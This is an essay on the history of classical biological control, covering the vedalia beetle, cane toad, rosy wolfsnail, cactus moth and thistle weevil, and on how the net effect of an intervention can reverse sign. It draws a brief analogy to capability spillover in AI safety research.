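# How often interventions in complex systems reverse sign, and what that means for AI safety work

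## Biological control and what it means for an intervention to reverse sign

Biological control is the use of living organisms to suppress pests and weeds. In its classical form, people collect an enemy of the pest from the region the pest came from and release it in the pest's new range, hoping it will establish and suppress the pest permanently. Governments and growers have done this for well over a century, against hundreds of insects and weeds. Some releases worked very well, many did little, and a few did enough damage to leave people or native wildlife worse off than if nothing had been released. An intervention reverses sign when, as in those few cases, its effect on balance is the opposite of what was intended. Many of these releases are decades old and their results are on record, so we can use them to study how often interventions reverse sign and whether anyone could have predicted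 it.

### The vedalia beetle

Cottony cushion scale is a sap-sucking insect from Australia that reached California around 1868. By 1886 it was wrecking southern California's young citrus industry. Growers tried washes and cyanide fumigation, but neither worked, and many abandoned or burned their trees. Charles Riley, the chief entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, suspected that the scale was harmless in Australia because something there was eating it. Congress would not pay for foreign travel, so Riley and others persuaded the State Department to send an assistant, Albert Koebele, to an exposition in Melbourne as its representative, according to UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale*. Koebele was mainly after a parasitic fly, but on 15 October 1888, in a garden in North Adelaide, he also found the vedalia beetle, a small red and black ladybird, feeding on a large scale insect.

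The first three shipments delivered 129 live beetles to D. W. Coquillett, the department's entomologist in Los Angeles. Coquillett put them on an infested orange tree under a tent and described the results in an 1889 article in *Insect Life*, the department's bulletin. By early April the beetles had eaten nearly every scale on the tree. Coquillett opened one side of the tent on 12 April, and by 12 June he had sent 10,555 beetles to 208 growers. At the end of 1889 Riley reported that the scale no longer mattered to citrus growing in California. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County had risen from 700 to 2,000 carloads in a year. The project cost about $1,500, excluding salaries.

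Hoddle, in *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos*, attributes the vedalia beetle's success to its diet and speed. The beetle produces 8 to 12 generations a year and the scale only 3 or 4, so the beetle can overtake an outbreak. It is also a specialist that feeds only on the scale and some of its close relatives. All of its feeding and breeding therefore acts against the pest, and when the pest runs out the beetle has nothing else to eat. J. R. Dobbins, a grower in the San Gabriel Valley, saw this happen. His 3,200 trees swarmed with beetles in early summer, and he gave away more than 60,000 beetles. By 31 July the scale had collapsed and so had the beetle population, and he posted a notice saying he had none left.

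Coquillett had some evidence of this narrow diet. He caged six larvae with black scales, a different pest, and after a week they had left the scales alone and eaten three of the other larvae. In a second cage, with scales from a peach tree, the larvae ate four of their own number. They also ignored plant lice from orange trees. His answer was right, although a handful of larvae and three kinds of alternative prey would hardly count as a test by modern standards.

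Some early claims overstated what even this beetle could do. Wolcott and Seín, in *A Year's Experience with the Cottony Cushion Scale in Puerto Rico*, quote a California entomologist who had watched fifty or more orange trees at Riverside become badly infested every spring for four years. The beetles arrived each April, cleared most of the scale, and disappeared in July. The few young scales they missed then had the rest of the year to multiply. A specialist predator's dependence on one pest keeps it from attacking other insects, but also keeps it from staying until the pest returns.

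### What people concluded from one success

The entomologist Paul DeBach later wrote that the project established biological control "like a shot heard around the world". More than fifty countries eventually had similar successes with the beetle or, less often, the fly. The Californian result also led to a long series of imports of other species to control other pests (Mills, *Biological Control, a Century of Pest Management*, 1990). The method became official doctrine in California. In *Bug vs. Bug*, a 1906 pamphlet for the state's horticultural commission, Isaac predicted that natural enemies would overcome every insect pest of plants, "even if it should require traversing the very ends of the earth".

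Isaac also wrote that each predator or parasite usually attacks only one kind of insect. That was nearly true of the vedalia, but the same pamphlet lists, among California's useful insects, ladybirds that eat "various scale insects" and "various aphids". It also praises a native parasite that had begun attacking the San Jose scale, an introduced orchard pest, and brought it under control. A parasite's ability to adopt a new host is useful when that host is a pest, but an imported parasite with the same ability could just as well attack a harmless native insect.

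Hoddle's *Classical Biological Control of Arthropods in the 21st Century* calls what came next a "ladybird fantasy", in which people came to see biological control as a panacea, but the later imports did not live up to it. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* reports that for most of the twentieth century, advocates often presented the method as free of risk. The vedalia could not support that conclusion, because one release of a beetle that is a very picky eater is good evidence about other picky beetles but little evidence about a toad.

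The same beetle, the vedalia, was also involved in an early reversal, described by the federal entomologist C. L. Marlatt in an account that Wolcott and Seín reprint. In the early 1890s a nurseryman in Hillsboro County, Florida, read about California's success and ordered some beetles for his own trees, though his pests were armoured scales, which the vedalia does not eat. The Californian official who shipped the beetles packed live cottony cushion scale in the box as food. The nurseryman released everything in the box, introducing cottony cushion scale to Florida. He burned his infested trees once he understood what he had done, but by 1898 the pest had spread through the district, and in 1899 entomologists brought in the vedalia to control it.

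### Agents, hosts and four kinds of outcome

Biologists use the term "agent" for the species they release to control a target species. The agent's host range is the set of species it can feed or breed on, which is narrow for a specialist and broad for a generalist. Biologists now estimate this range before a release by offering the agent other species in quarantine, which is called host-range testing. A non-target effect is any effect of the agent on a species other than its target. The effect is direct if the agent itself eats or parasitises that species, and indirect if it passes through a third species.

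Indirect effects are harder to foresee, and they can occur even when an agent has a narrow diet. If a specialist establishes but only slightly reduces the pest, it still has plenty of food and stays abundant. It may then become a steady food supply for local predators, whose numbers rise and who eat more of their usual native prey as well. Hoddle draws on theoretical work to make this point, which implies that a partly effective agent can be more dangerous than a fully effective one. Growers caused a different kind of indirect effect in the 1940s when they sprayed DDT in California's citrus orchards. The spray disrupted the vedalia's control of cottony cushion scale, and the scale rebounded to damaging levels. Other insecticides did the same in the 1950s, the 1970s and around 2000.

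A release can end in four ways. The agent may suppress the pest without unwanted side effects, as the vedalia did in California. It may have no effect, which is common, since only about one programme in ten against insects and their relatives achieves full control. It may suppress the pest and harm something else, but still do more good than harm. Most people expect this result from the enemies of the emerald ash borer, a beetle now threatening North America's roughly 8 billion ash trees, according to Daniel Gruner, an entomologist who works on its biological control. He told Undark that some native insects may suffer, but probably far less than the forests would gain. In the fourth case, the harm outweighs the benefit.

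Only this last outcome, net harm, is a sign reversal. A failed release is also a small loss, because somebody paid for it, but the term would be useless if it covered wasted money as well as ecological damage. The Florida shipment shows how small a difference can separate a failed release from a harmful one. Beetles alone would have starved and had no effect, because the trees had nothing for them to eat, but the box also contained live scales, which made the release harmful.

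### Whose interests, how long, and compared with what

The net effect of an intervention is its total benefits minus its total harms, on a stated measure over a stated period. A different choice of measure, period or counterfactual (what would have happened without the intervention) can flip the sign.

In an invented example, an agency releases an insect to control a weed on grazing land, and ranchers gain 10 units of value a year for twenty years. The insect has no other effect for the first ten years, then spreads to a native plant and does 25 units of damage a year for the remaining ten. Without the insect, the agency might have left the weed alone, which counts as zero, or paid for herbicide, which would have given the ranchers 8 units a year and done 15 units of damage a year to native plants for all twenty years.

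| Interests counted | Period | Compared with | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranchers only | 20 years | Leaving the weed alone | +200 |
| Ranchers and native plants | First 10 years | Leaving the weed alone | +100 |
| Ranchers and native plants | 20 years | Leaving the weed alone | −50 |
| Ranchers and native plants | 20 years | Spraying herbicide | +90 |

The last row compares the release with spraying, which would have produced 160 units of benefit for the ranchers and 300 units of damage to plants, a total of −140. The release totals −50, which is a net harm but 90 units better than spraying. The same insect, with the same effects on the same plants, therefore counts as a success in the first, second and last rows and as a reversal in the third.

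The result also depends heavily on the 25, which is a judgment about how much cattle feed a native plant is worth. If that value had been 15, the twenty-year result against doing nothing would have been +50. Farmers and conservationists tend to disagree about such values, since crops and native insects have no common price. *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions* (2024) avoids the problem by scoring both benefits and risks in terms of native biodiversity. That suits a case like the Galapagos Islands, where cottony cushion scale appeared in 1982 and infested at least 62 native or endemic plant species. Conservation staff released the vedalia there in 2002. By 2009 it had reduced the scale to harmless levels on many of those plants, and researchers had found no sign of it attacking other insects. An exchange rate is still needed when a release protects orchards but harms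 native moths.

The right counterfactual is often unclear even for famous cases. Compared with no remedy, the vedalia beetle probably saved southern California's citrus. But Koebele had gone to Australia for the fly, and a Californian official had already released some of those flies near San Francisco in early 1888, before Koebele sailed. According to UC Riverside, later research found that the fly alone would have controlled the scale just as dramatically in the citrus districts of 1890. If so, the beetle mostly sped up control in those years, and became essential only later, when growers planted in the hot interior, where the fly does poorly. Its effect was still positive, but much smaller than the legend suggests. An agent with modest side effects and an equally good substitute could easily have a negative net effect compared with using that substitute.

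Abram, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Weighing consequences of action and inaction in invasive insect management* that decision-makers become counterproductively cautious when they examine the risks of releasing a control agent but ignore the risks of leaving the invader alone. Releasing a harmful agent may still be better than leaving the pest unchecked. But if the pest would have declined on its own, releasing even a mildly harmful agent looks worse than doing nothing.

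### Three thresholds of harm

People who ask how often biological control does harm may have any of three thresholds in mind, and the answers differ widely.

The lowest threshold is any unwanted effect, which includes every recorded attack on a species other than the target, even one with no further consequences. Hariet Hinz, who has tallied such records for agents used against weeds, told Undark that her count includes an insect "just nibbling on a plant but not surviving". This threshold is useful for checking whether researchers predicted an agent's diet correctly, but it is a very poor measure of damage.

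A stricter threshold is documented harm to a population, meaning evidence that the agent has reduced another species' numbers, or stopped it reproducing normally, in at least part of its range. Gathering this evidence takes fieldwork, which nobody did for much of the record. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* notes that early researchers who followed up a release often checked only whether the pest had declined. Small losses among native species may have gone unnoticed, so any count at this threshold is a minimum.

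Net harm is the highest threshold and the only one that amounts to sign reversal. Establishing it requires estimates of both benefits and harms, plus a counterfactual. The benefits are less certain than one might expect, and Mills complains that poor evaluation left many projects "optimistically labelled successes". An agent can cross the population threshold and still be well worth having, so evidence that an insect eats native plants is not enough to show that its release backfired.

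### AI safety work and the same question

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It can also increase capabilities, which are what those systems are able to do, as opposed to how safely they do it. For example, a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts users, money and competitors. An increase in capabilities that results from work meant to improve safety is called a capability spillover. Some spillover may be harmless or even welcome. But anyone who thinks that more capable systems are more dangerous, or that the world needs time to prepare for them, will count it as a harm, and enough of it could outweigh the safety gained. Whether it does depends on the same choices as in the ranching example, above all on whether someone else would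 have found the method a few months later anyway. When these questions can't be settled, the work has sign uncertainty, which means the people doing it don't know whether its net effect is good or bad. Dobbins could check on the vedalia by walking through his grove and looking for living scales. There is not yet a comparable way to measure how much danger a piece of safety research has removed, or how much it has added by speeding up AI development.

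## The cane toad and the rosy wolfsnail: predators released without testing

The vedalia beetle ate almost nothing but its target. In 1935 government scientists in Queensland released the cane toad, which eats almost anything it can swallow, and twenty years later Hawaii's agriculture board did much the same with the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail. Neither animal controlled its pest, and both did lasting damage to native wildlife. People who say that biological control backfires tend to have these cases in mind, so it matters whether anyone could have foreseen the damage.

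### A hundred and one toads

Queensland's cane growers were losing crops to scarab beetles, whose grubs live in the soil and eat the roots. The proposed remedy was the cane toad, a large, poisonous toad from Central and South America. Growers had already carried it around the Caribbean, and in 1932 Raquel Dexter read a paper on its use against cane beetles to an international sugar congress in Puerto Rico. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist with Hawaii's sugar planters, chaired the session and took toads home to Honolulu. In 1935 he helped Reginald Mungomery, of Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, catch 102 toads on suburban lawns in one night, according to the Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad*. One died at sea, and the other 101 went into a pen with a pond at Gordonvale, near Cairns, where they were laying eggs by 1 July. On 19 August Mungomery and a colleague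 released 2,400 toads.

The evidence that cane toads controlled beetles was thin. Beetle numbers had fallen in Puerto Rico after the toads arrived, but according to *Of Toads and May beetles*, W. J. Freeland argued in 1984 that the real cause was extreme wet and dry seasons between 1930 and 1936. Too little data survives to settle the question. The Queensland bureau had not established whether the toad would eat cane beetles at all, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, and nobody studied what else the toad might do. Nigel Turvey, writing in Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*, points out that the grubs were underground and the adult beetles could fly, so a surface-dwelling animal was badly placed to catch either.

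Turvey writes that the toad's supporters included Australia's main scientific research body, the sugar industry and the Queensland government. The one public opponent was Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, who heard about the release from Pemberton. Froggatt wrote that the toad had no enemies, ate everything and bred all year, and "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Eminent scientists called him "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of "an incurable bias".

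The federal health department took Froggatt seriously and banned further releases. Cane growers' organisations across the state protested in November 1935, as the State Library of Queensland records, and newspapers in Brisbane and Sydney supported releasing the toads. Queensland's premier appealed to the prime minister, who overruled the department in 1936, and thousands more toads were released that September. The ban had probably come too late, because 2,400 toads were already loose and a female can lay 20,000 eggs or more.

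### What happened to the sugar and the lizards

For 85 years nobody checked whether the toads had helped the growers. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown then did so in *A famous failure* (2020), and found no significant rise in sugar production after the release. They suggest that the toads ate ants and poisoned monitor lizards, both of which prey on the beetles, and helped rodents that eat cane and can safely eat toads. This explanation is tentative, but if it is right, the toads may have harmed the growers as well as the wildlife.

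The wildlife died mostly from eating toads. Australia has no native toads, so its frog-eating predators had not evolved resistance to toad poison, and many die after eating a single toad. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two large monitor lizards at 45 sites, some still free of toads and others invaded up to 80 years earlier. Earlier studies had measured falls of more than 90% in numbers of the yellow-spotted monitor, which lives on tropical floodplains. The new counts showed the same collapse as soon as toads arrived, and no sign of recovery at most sites, including those invaded earliest. The lace monitor, which lives in eastern forests, was largely unaffected.

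Comparing the sites can mislead because they differ in other ways. Small mammals, an important food for both lizards, were about twelve times scarcer in the tropics than on the east coast, which may have led the yellow-spotted monitors to eat more toads and slowed their recovery. But more wild monitors survived when researchers taught them to avoid toads, which is direct evidence that toads cause the deaths.

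The effects on other species varied. Some populations of freshwater crocodile fell significantly and others hardly changed, according to *Taking the bait*. Quolls, which are cat-sized marsupial predators, died in large numbers, the biologist Rick Shine said in Science Friday's *How Cannibalistic Tadpoles Could Curb Invasive Cane Toads* (2025). *Frogs in the spotlight*, a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain, found that none of the main native frog species there was less common at the end than at the beginning, even though the toad is a bigger competitor.

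### What anyone could have checked in 1935

Downie (2023) concludes that the consequences of introducing an alien species are hard to predict, which is about half true of the cane toad.

The toad's failure to control the beetles was predictable. The scientists had toads in a pen for eight weeks and beetles in the fields outside, so they could have tested whether the toads ate them, and Turvey says that Queensland's own entomologists had already made observations that counted against the plan. The danger to predators would also have been easy to discover, by giving one toad to a monitor lizard and watching for an afternoon. The collectors in Honolulu avoided the poison glands when they picked the toads up, so they had some idea that the toads were poisonous. Froggatt came close to identifying the problem when he wrote that the toad had no enemies, but the harm was to the animals that tried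 to eat it.

Ordinary host-range testing would have missed this, because it covers what the agent eats, and the harm here was to animals that ate the agent. Even if a cage test had shown that the toads killed lizards, the release might have gone ahead, since nobody involved was responsible for weighing harm to lizards against the benefit to the sugar crop.

The scale of the invasion was much harder to foresee. Toads in Hawaii stay close to home, but in Australia they have spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometres, into deserts and cold mountains. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* describes how the toads at the western front now disperse far faster than the others. Ward-Fear and Shine (2024) expected them to reach Broome, on the far side of the continent, within a few years. Shine and Phillips, in *Unwelcome and unpredictable*,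 also count the later attempts to forecast the toad's spread and impact among science's failures. A careful entomologist in 1935 could have learned that the toad was useless and dangerous, but not that its population would exceed 200 million.

### The rosy wolfsnail

The giant African snail reached Hawaii in 1936. By the 1950s, parts of Oahu had an estimated 600,000 to 800,000 of them per hectare, eating crops and disgusting the public. Hawaii's Board of Agriculture and Forestry decided that chemicals would cost too much and looked for predators instead. Between 1948 and 1963 it imported 30 kinds and released 21, including the rosy wolfsnail, a fast-moving snail from Florida that hunts other snails. The board released 616 on Oahu in 1955, and within three years it had collected 12,000 of their descendants to send to other parts of Oahu, to other Hawaiian islands and abroad. Geneticists have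 since found that the "rosy wolfsnail" was at least two species, which suggests that no one had examined the snails closely.

Officials reported success because giant snail numbers fell after the wolfsnail arrived, but giant snails also declined on islands with no wolfsnails. On Moorea, in French Polynesia, they crashed in 1978, just after the release, even in valleys the predator had not reached. On the nearby islands of Huahine, Raiatea and Tahaa, they declined before the wolfsnail arrived. Invading populations often boom and then collapse, and disease may have caused the collapse in this case. People release predators when a pest is at its worst, which is also when it is most likely to decline by itself, so a useless predator can look effective. Dexter's toads may likewise have been credited with a decline that the weather caused.

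There is no good evidence that the wolfsnail controlled the giant snail over the long term anywhere. People eradicated the giant snail in a few places where they caught the invasion early. Florida did so by 1975, with 67,000 person-hours of work and $700,000. Queensland used pesticide and hand-picking to eradicate a small outbreak in Gordonvale soon after finding it in 1977.

The native tree snails were highly vulnerable to the wolfsnail. One Hawaiian species takes three to five years to mature and then produces about seven young a year, so even a slight rise in deaths can wipe out a population. Moorea had thousands of *Partula* tree snails per hectare in the 1960s and 1970s. They were declining within five years of the wolfsnail's release, and after ten years only scattered remnants were left. On Raiatea, every *Partula* species went extinct within twelve years except one that lives high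 in the mountains, above the wolfsnail's permanent range. Biologists attribute the extinction of 30 Society Islands species in the same family to the wolfsnail, along with an estimated 134 land snail extinctions worldwide.

These figures are most reliable for the Society Islands, where the date of each collapse matches the date the wolfsnail arrived. They are less certain for Hawaii, where habitat loss, rats and shell collectors had long been killing snails. The Bailey-Matthews National Shell Museum puts the loss at about 90% of Hawaii's 750 land snail species, but surveys over the past decade suggest that about 290 survive, which would put the loss nearer 60%. Columbia University's *Introduced Species Summary Project* adds the loss of 24 of Mauritius's 106 endemic snails, but this is doubtful because snails on the Indian Ocean islands evolved alongside native predatory molluscs, breed faster,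 and have coexisted with the wolfsnail for decades. It is also hard to separate the wolfsnail's effect there from that of rats and forest clearance.

Hawaii had quarantine, so testing the wolfsnail would have been even easier than testing the toad. But when people ran experiments before a release, they often tested only whether the wolfsnail would eat the giant snail. Putting a native snail in the same cage would have shown that the predator was a generalist, and it was about to be released among hundreds of species found nowhere else. Nobody could have calculated the number of extinctions from that test, because the figures on how slowly tree snails breed came later.

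The harm from the toad was mostly unexamined, but specialists in molluscs warned about the wolfsnail's threat to native snails from 1955, the year of its first release. By 1969 one of them had described the results as a catastrophe. The South Pacific Commission, a regional intergovernmental body, still recommended the wolfsnail for French Polynesia, where Tahiti received it in 1974, and agencies continued releasing it elsewhere until 1993.

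### Were these just commercial blunders?

One could argue that businesses chasing a profit made the famous mistakes, so these cases reveal little about people who are trying to protect nature. Messing and Wright (2006) similarly argue in *Biological control of invasive species* that most releases of vertebrates and snails came before governments oversaw biological control. For example, a small group of farmers brought the mongoose to Hawaii in 1883 to kill rats in the cane, and it became a serious predator of native birds.

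Government entomologists released the cane toad under the quarantine rules of the day, with the prime minister's eventual approval. A government board released the rosy wolfsnail 65 years after Hawaii first regulated such imports. Profit wasn't always the motive for releasing a predator. Public health authorities spread the mosquitofish, a small American fish, around the world to eat mosquito larvae, and it has harmed native fish and amphibians in many of the places where they released it.

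The objection has some merit. The toad and the wolfsnail were meant to protect farming, and the people running those projects measured effects on farming, if they measured any. A conservation agency would be more likely to look for dead tree snails. The conservation staff who released the vedalia beetle in the Galapagos had a good result, but they had also chosen an insect with a very narrow diet, so we can't tell from this case whether the motive or the diet made the difference. The diet seems the more likely explanation, because what an animal eats doesn't depend on why people released it.

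### Trying to undo it

A farmer who regrets using a pesticide can stop spraying, but nobody can recall a released animal once it has bred for a few generations. According to *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas*, collecting adult toads has little effect by itself because the survivors lay so many eggs.

Shine's group is trying to control Australia's cane toads with the toads' own tadpoles, which eat newly laid toad eggs and can destroy 99% of a clutch. The researchers use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disable the pathway that makes a hormone tadpoles need to turn into toads. The edited animals, which the group calls Peter Pans, stay in the pond as tadpoles and eat any eggs laid there. In May 2025 Shine said he did not want to be the person who "repeated the folly from 1935", and described a cautious sequence of trials, from the laboratory to outdoor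 enclosures and then to isolated ponds.

A Peter Pan tadpole never grows up, so it can't breed. That makes it much safer than the original toad but much weaker, because people must restock each pond when the tadpoles die. Shine's first targets are small islands and semi-desert, where toads depend on a few artificial ponds. Landholders there can also get rid of toads by replacing earthen dams with raised tanks that toads can't climb into. The journalist Elizabeth Kolbert told Science Friday that covering the continent would take millions of edited tadpoles, and the toads might evolve a defence. An earlier project to engineer a less poisonous toad produced a couple of animals and seems to have gone no further.

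Ninety-one years after the release, other researchers have given up on removing the toads and are trying to protect the predators instead. Scientific American describes a team that released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads ahead of the invasion front. Young toads make a monitor lizard sick without killing it, so the team hoped the lizards would learn to avoid toads before the deadly adults arrived. The Colossal Foundation (2026), the charitable arm of a biotechnology company, reports a first demonstration of engineered resistance to toad poison for the northern quoll, an approach that now looks more practical than removing the toads.

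The main remedies for the native snails are fences and captive breeding. On Moorea, conservationists returned *Partula* to a fenced plot, but the fence failed and wolfsnails ate them all. Zoos still breed several *Partula* species and have been releasing them in the Society Islands since 2015. In Bermuda, keepers have successfully bred a native snail that was close to extinction in 2004 and released large numbers on an island reserve with no wolfsnails. In Hawaii, *Achatinella apexfulva* died out before keepers could breed enough snails to release any into the wild.

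The wolfsnail now seems to have vanished from the lowlands of Raiatea, where a 2017 survey found only old shells. The native tree snails had gone long before. By 2017, a predatory flatworm from New Guinea, which agriculture departments had released on other islands to control the giant snail, had reached Raiatea.

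## The cactus moth and the thistle weevil: specialists that attacked native plants

A species with a fairly narrow diet can still harm native plants when released. Unlike the cane toad and the rosy wolfsnail, which ate almost anything, the cactus moth eats prickly pears (cacti of the genus *Opuntia*) and the thistle weevil eats thistles. Scientists examined both insects before releasing them and got their diets roughly right, yet both have seriously damaged native plants in North America.

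### Prickly pear in Australia

By the 1920s prickly pears from the Americas had overrun about 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, and half of that land was too overgrown to farm. The Commonwealth Prickly Pear Board, appointed in 1920, sent entomologists to the Americas to find the cactus's natural enemies. They tested more than thirty insects, according to the National Archives of Australia's *Waging war on the prickly pear*, hoping to find one that would destroy the cactus and spare "economic" species, meaning crops.

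The best of them was an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*. The female stacks 70 to 90 eggs into a stick that looks like a cactus spine. The larvae bore into a cactus pad together through a single hole, which probably helps them get past the gum the plant secretes. They then hollow out the pad.

Two early shipments failed. A third left Buenos Aires in March 1925 with about 3,000 eggs, and within a year of its arrival the board's staff had bred some 2.5 million. They began releases in early 1926 and by 1930 had distributed about 2.75 billion eggs. The entomologist A. P. Dodd estimated that killing one hectare of dense prickly pear took 25 million larvae. At that rate the distributed eggs could have cleared only about 110 hectares, so moths bred in the wild must have done nearly all the clearing. But the moth by itself spread only 16 to 24 kilometres in two and a half years, so people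 had to distribute it to clear the pear quickly. Raghu and Walton (2007), in *Understanding the Ghost of Cactoblastis Past*, call the intensive rearing and wide distribution critical to the campaign's rapid success.

Dodd described a stretch of the Moonie River where, in August 1930, prickly pear ran almost unbroken for 240 kilometres. Two years later, 90% of it had collapsed. By 1933, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Prickly pear eradication*, an estimated 80% of the infested land in Queensland was clear, and 50–60% in New South Wales. Zimmermann, Bloem and Klein (2004), in *Biology, History, Threat, Surveillance and Control of the Cactus Moth, Cactoblastis cactorum*, credit the moth with clearing 25 million hectares, but that is roughly the whole infested area, and control was never as good near the coast. Even so, when the cactus grew back in 1932 and 1933, the moths recovered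 and ate it again, and most of the land has stayed clear since without further releases.

The moth has a narrow diet compared with a toad, but in South America it feeds on almost every kind of prickly pear. In starvation tests, it could not develop on any plant outside the cactus family. Australia has no native cacti, so the moth had no native plants to eat there. Zimmermann, Moran and Hoffmann, in *The Renowned Cactus Moth, Cactoblastis cactorum*, call its release there and in the Old World "rational and safe".

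The moth was less successful in South Africa. The target there was a woody, tree-sized cactus that the larvae could not easily kill. They destroyed young plants and slowed the cactus's spread, but never completely cleared even half a hectare. Some farmers grew a spineless form of the same cactus, and officials foresaw and accepted the damage to those crops before they released the moth in 1933.

### Nevis, Cuba and Florida

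In 1957 British entomologists took cactus moths from South Africa to Nevis, a small Caribbean island where cacti were replacing the grass on overgrazed pasture. The cacti were native, so the release was intended to damage native plants. The moth controlled them very effectively, and people took it to Montserrat and Antigua in 1960 and to Grand Cayman in 1970. Nobody contested the Nevis release at the time. Louda, Pemberton and colleagues (2003) report in *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* that nobody considered its effects on conservation beforehand or studied them afterwards. They think the moth may have driven some cacti close to extinction on Nevis and Grand Cayman.

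The moth also reached countries that had decided against introducing it. Cuba decided not to import it in the early 1970s, but people found it there in 1974. The United States considered releasing it in the 1960s but declined, partly to protect Mexico's cactus growers and partly because prickly pears feed livestock and wildlife. The moth appeared in the Florida Keys in 1989.

Nobody knows how the cactus moth reached Florida. It may have flown or been blown from island to island, or it may equally have travelled in freight. During the 1980s more than 300,000 prickly pears a year entered Miami from the Dominican Republic, and between 1981 and 1986 inspectors intercepted the moth's larvae 13 times at the city's ports.

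One of the cacti the cactus moth eats in Florida is *Opuntia stricta*, the same species it had cleared from Queensland. In one Florida study the moth damaged up to 90% of the plants, and 15% of those the researchers monitored died. It also attacks the semaphore cactus, a critically endangered species of the Florida Keys that had already lost much of its habitat. The moth's effect was strongly positive in Queensland, where *Opuntia stricta* was a foreign weed and farmers got their land back, but negative in Florida, where the cactus is native and had not been a problem.

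The larger worry is that the moth will spread west. Zimmermann and colleagues count 79 prickly pear species at risk, of which 51 grow only in Mexico, nine only in the United States and 19 in both. Mexico also grows prickly pear on about 60,000 hectares, for fruit, vegetables and fodder, and has the plant on its flag. The count covers species the moth could probably eat and is not a forecast of extinctions. Zimmermann and colleagues advise against predicting disaster directly from the Australian experience, since climate, predators and the defences of individual cacti will all affect the outcome.

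For some years US and Mexican agencies held the moth back by removing host plants and releasing sterilised moths, and they eradicated outbreaks on two Mexican islands. The United States later cancelled its regional programme. In 2017 the moth appeared near the Texas coast, and by the end of 2023 it occupied about 27,000 square kilometres of the state. It first moved south-west at about 46 kilometres a year, but between 2022 and 2023 it advanced only about three kilometres. Hard winters and drought probably killed many moths. The spread may also have slowed because wasps and flies that attack Texas's native cactus moths have begun attacking this species too.

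Researchers now want to release a parasitic wasp from Argentina, *Apanteles opuntiarum*, to control the moth. The US Department of Agriculture's plant and animal health agency, APHIS, took public comments on the proposal until 10 October 2026, according to its *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents*. The wasp appears to specialize in the cactus moth, but North America has native moths that live in very similar ways, so the safety of releasing it depends on how strictly it keeps to the cactus moth.

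### What scientists knew about the thistle weevil

Musk thistle is a European plant that became a weed in North American pastures. To control it, Canada released the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* in 1968, and the United States followed in 1969. The weevil lays its eggs on thistle flower heads, and its larvae develop inside the heads and destroy the seed. Musk thistle belongs to the genus *Carduus*, which is related to *Cirsium*, a genus with more than 90 species in North America.

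The scientists who assessed the weevil knew that it used both *Carduus* and *Cirsium* thistles. In the wild in Europe, they found it on seven of nine *Carduus* species and four of 17 *Cirsium* species. In cages, adult weevils accepted 12 of 16 European thistles. The only North American species they were offered was the wavyleaf thistle, whose leaves they sometimes ate and sometimes refused.

That test covered only adults eating leaves, although the larvae do the important damage in the flower heads. The scientists tested egg-laying and larval development only on four European thistles. The larvae completed their development on all four, including two *Cirsium* species. Adults from the *Cirsium* species were about 10% smaller than their parents, which had come from musk thistle.

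So the assessors had good reason to expect some attack on native thistles. They expected it to be minor because the weevil generally preferred musk thistle, its larvae survived less well and grew smaller on *Cirsium*, and native thistles grew too sparsely to support many weevils. Few people minded the remaining risk, and some ranchers considered damage to native thistles a bonus.

This was normal for the period. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reports that before 1960 researchers tested crops, if they tested anything. Over the next thirty years they added relatives of the weed, but usually chose them from the weed's home region. They increasingly included native plants from the planned release region only from about 1990, as values and laws changed.

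### Platte thistle

Entomologists soon found the weevil breeding on native thistles. In California it used 17 *Cirsium* species, three of them rare. Some of the weevils that emerged from these were larger than those from *Carduus*, the reverse of what the cage tests had suggested. By 2001 the weevil was using 22 native species across North America.

The clearest measurements of harm come from Nebraska, where the ecologist Svata Louda was already studying Platte thistle, a native of sand prairie. The weevil had reached the study sites by 1993, although no musk thistle or other foreign thistle grew there. By 1996 it had cut Platte thistle's seed production by 85.9%, in addition to what native insects were eating. The plant's density in the study plots then fell sharply. A native fly that feeds in the same flower heads also declined.

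Losing seed does not always reduce a plant population. A population holds steady when each plant leaves, on average, one offspring that survives to reproduce. That number is the plant's seed output multiplied by each seed's chance of surviving to reproduce. If seed output falls to 14.1% of its earlier level, that chance must rise about sevenfold (1 ÷ 0.141 ≈ 7.1) to keep the population steady. Some plants can partly make up the loss, because seedlings often survive better when they are less crowded. Platte thistle had little capacity to do so. Before the weevil came, experiments had shown that seed-eating by native insects already reduced the number of seedlings and the density of adult plants. Those earlier records also make the Nebraska evidence much better than the before-and-after stories about giant snails.

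The assessors' three reassurances failed for different reasons. The weevil's preference for musk thistle protects a native plant only while musk thistle is available, and there was none on the Nebraska prairie. The cage results for a few European *Cirsium* species did not apply to all the American ones. The decline of Platte thistle showed that native thistles were not too sparse to be harmed.

When Louda and others published the Nebraska results in *Science* in August 1997, the ecologist Donald Strong called them "biocontrol gone haywire", according to UC Davis' *Researcher Calls for More Careful Use of Biological Controls*. Strong still regarded biological control as a valuable tool. In some places the weevil has worked as intended, cutting musk thistle's seed by more than 90%. The Nebraska plots had no musk thistle to control, so the weevil did only harm there. Whether it has done net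 harm across the continent depends on how much weight one gives to better pasture and to native thistles.

### How a correct forecast can still mislead

The entomologists who took the cactus moth to Nevis correctly predicted that it would suppress the island's cacti, but the moth could spread beyond Nevis. An assessment of an animal that breeds and travels has to cover everywhere it might eventually live, including places it can reach only in a shipment of potted plants. For a prickly pear specialist in the Caribbean, that meant Florida and Mexico. The Americans who rejected the moth in the 1960s had considered Mexico, but their refusal could not keep out moths already established on nearby islands.

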